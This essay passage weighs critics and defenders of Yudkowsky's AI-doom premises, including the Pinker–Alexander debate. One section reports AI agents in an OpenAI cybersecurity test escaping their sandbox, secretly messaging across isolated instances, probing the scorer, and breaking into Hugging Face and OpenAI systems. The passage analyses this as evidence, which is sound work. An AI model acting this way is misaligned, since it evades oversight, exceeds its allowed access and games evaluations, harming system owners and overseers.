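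Chilson has found a real weakness, but a definition can't do as much harm as he suggests, because it can't bring a machine into existence. If we accept the definition, the open question is whether training will produce a system that steers the world better than people do, rather than one that only scores well on tests. The authors then have to defend a claim about AI development that they could otherwise have passed off as a claim about the power of intelligence. Chilson also says they believe superintelligence will "inevitably" kill everyone, but in the essay, at least, Yudkowsky allowed that people could in principle survive it.

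Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) expected Yudkowsky and Soares's book to contain evidence and complain that they found "vague theoretical arguments" with parables and analogies. They run a company that aims to automate as much work as it can, so they have an obvious interest in whether the book's argument holds. They are right about the parables, but theory can be good evidence, as it was at Los Alamos. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, lack a theory that lets other people redo the calculation.

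### Pinker and Alexander

The longest public argument over these questions began in September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, angry about Steven Pinker's posts on AI, challenged him to a debate on X. Neither man was writing about the TIME essay, but much of what they said bears on its premises.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined a debate because he considers debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He apologized for any offense, stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", and gave four arguments. Alexander replied soon afterward on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonorable.

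Pinker first argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing AI. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it is limited by what it can learn about the world from observation and experiment. If he's right, "smarter than people" in premise A is too vague to be a threshold, and premise D is doubtful because no machine would be better than us at everything that matters in a conflict.

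Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be still more intelligent, and that his case needs nothing more philosophical. He also cites psychologists' findings that scores on different mental tasks tend to correlate in rats and primates as well as people. In one study of AI models he cites, a single factor accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in scores on tests ranging from grammar to programming.

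He also mentions a 2017 joke paper that "proves" machines can never be bigger than humans, since a thing can be tall but thin, or wide but hollow. But people can easily say that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

Alexander has the stronger case in this exchange, partly because of Pinker's record. In 2022 they disagreed about whether later models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two on a table. Pinker expected that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 handled such sums easily, as Alexander had predicted. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and evening had been alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would "improve exponentially". OpenAI now says an unreleased model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

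Alexander's argument is weaker when he says that nobody has a compelling reason to expect the improvement to level off at any particular point. That's true, but it doesn't show how far the improvement will go. The more interesting half of Pinker's argument is about how fast a machine could learn things that nobody has yet tested in a laboratory. The 80 percent figure is no evidence about that, because it comes from tests that people wrote and could mark.

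An older exchange shows how that half might affect premise D. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania published emails he exchanged with Pinker after writing an article on diminishing returns to intelligence, the idea that each increase in intelligence adds less power than the last. Weather forecasting illustrates this. Computers have become millions of times faster since the 1970s, but the range of useful forecasts has grown by only about a day per decade. If politics and war are like the weather, a vastly more intelligent machine might foresee and control them only slightly better than we do. But even a slight advantage can win if it is used often enough.

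Pinker's other points appear in IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of The Decoder's report on the letter. He says doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate and assume an AI madly pursuing one goal. He worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints, and thinks careful engineering based on independent oversight, accountability and human control will do more about them than talk of doom.

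The point about domination doesn't answer the argument. Four years earlier, Pinker had described his opponents as imagining that a clever tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", and readers on the Alignment Forum objected at the time that nobody had argued this. The tulip machine disables the switch because the switch gets in the way of its goal, not out of any desire to dominate.

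His objection about the single goal is much stronger, because the island example depends on a machine that cares only about tulips. A system with many competing aims, some learned from human writing, might give people's wishes enough weight to leave the switch alone. Yudkowsky would say nobody knows how to ensure that, and Pinker would say engineers can work on it gradually, so this part of the dispute is really about E and F.

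Pinker then hurt his case on F by admitting that he had underrated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he had argued that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine wouldn't be foolish enough to give it control without testing it first, an argument that depends on companies being careful.

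In late November, Pinker (2026) published a long rejoinder in Quillette, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with the ending of "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with hidden biological weapons, and notes that 2027 is about six weeks away. Alexander and his co-authors had called 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later, as Pinker admits, and the killing in their scenario happens in 2030. Pinker's joke about the date is therefore slightly unfair, and it doesn't address the scenario's reasoning.

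In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody written in Rand's voice, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's description of estimates such as Alexander's 25 to 30 percent as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also has Rand observe that both men think AI is dangerous, want it regulated and oppose banning it. If that's right, neither man defended Yudkowsky's proposed shutdown in the most prominent argument about his premises.

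### GPT-5 and the break-in at Hugging Face

Yudkowsky's essay mentioned GPT-5 as a possible threshold for self-awareness, though some readers thought he meant a threshold for extinction. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance that Alexander cites, while GPT-4 scores about 126. That is a big improvement on tasks, but nobody has a comparable test for awareness, so we know about as much about that question as we did in 2023.

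Humanity also survived the release of GPT-5, which counts slightly against anyone who had expected that model to be fatal. Suppose you thought two theories equally likely, one giving GPT-5 a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and the other giving it none. After a harmless release, you would lower the first theory from 50 percent to about 47. Yudkowsky hadn't committed to even 10 percent for that model, so its release is very weak evidence against him. It is better evidence that Aaronson was right to see gaps between this particular training run and the end of the world.

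The break-in at Hugging Face is more informative. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

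In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the newsletter version of his Dispatch article, Singal says that the agents also hacked OpenAI's own systems and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. He says the incident is "clearly" an example of what doomers had described, a machine that does harm without malice because it single-mindedly pursues its task. He also complains that OpenAI restricted METR's access, so the public account may be missing something important.

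For premise B, this is evidence that training can produce agents that break rules to get a better score. It isn't evidence that they are indifferent to human life, because nobody's life was at stake. The evidence supports instrumental convergence fairly well, since the agents acquired access, information and allies while pursuing a narrow goal.

One agent used a file name to tell another to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for dying without coming back. This is consistent with the theory, which holds that survival matters only as a means to the goal, so an agent should give itself up if others can finish the work. But we should be careful not to read too much into the wording. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk mentions the suggestion that AI systems learn how to behave from the science fiction in their training data. Agents trained on many stories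 about heroic sacrifice may just be imitating their language.

The incident supports the part of A about a laboratory crossing a line without noticing, though the line was a security boundary and not human intelligence. It supports C less than the headlines suggested, since the agents only moved from some computers to others, and it doesn't support D at all. As for E, people did have a second try. OpenAI contained the agents, published a report and paused some of its training. Yudkowsky can accept all of that and still hold E, because E is about a system strong enough to win, and these agents weren't.

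Mounk asked Jerry Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer and longtime AI entrepreneur (not the Craig Kaplan who debated Shapira), why the break-in didn't worry him more. Kaplan wouldn't rule out extinction by AI but put it "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow", and blamed films for the fear. Under the table's rules, that counts as dismissing the whole idea without addressing a premise. The comparison is also poor because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI, and no similar effort is making an alien landing more likely.

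Zack Korman, a cybersecurity expert who worried about AI doom a decade ago and no longer does, has an actual argument against D and E. He debated Shapira after the break-in, in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. Korman thinks humanity would easily defeat "a country of Einsteins in a data center". He expects AI to cause harms short of extinction, each of which would give people a chance to stop. Shapira objected that he couldn't see anyone at the AI companies with a big red button. Korman answered that the warning could come from a different company, as had just happened with Hugging Face.

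Korman said that if OpenAI found it couldn't stop its own system, Donald Trump "goes in there and just drone strikes them". This last resort is nearly the same as the airstrike in Yudkowsky's essay, but Korman would use it after a failure that people had survived, while Yudkowsky wanted states to be ready to use it before any failure because he didn't expect anyone to survive the first serious one.
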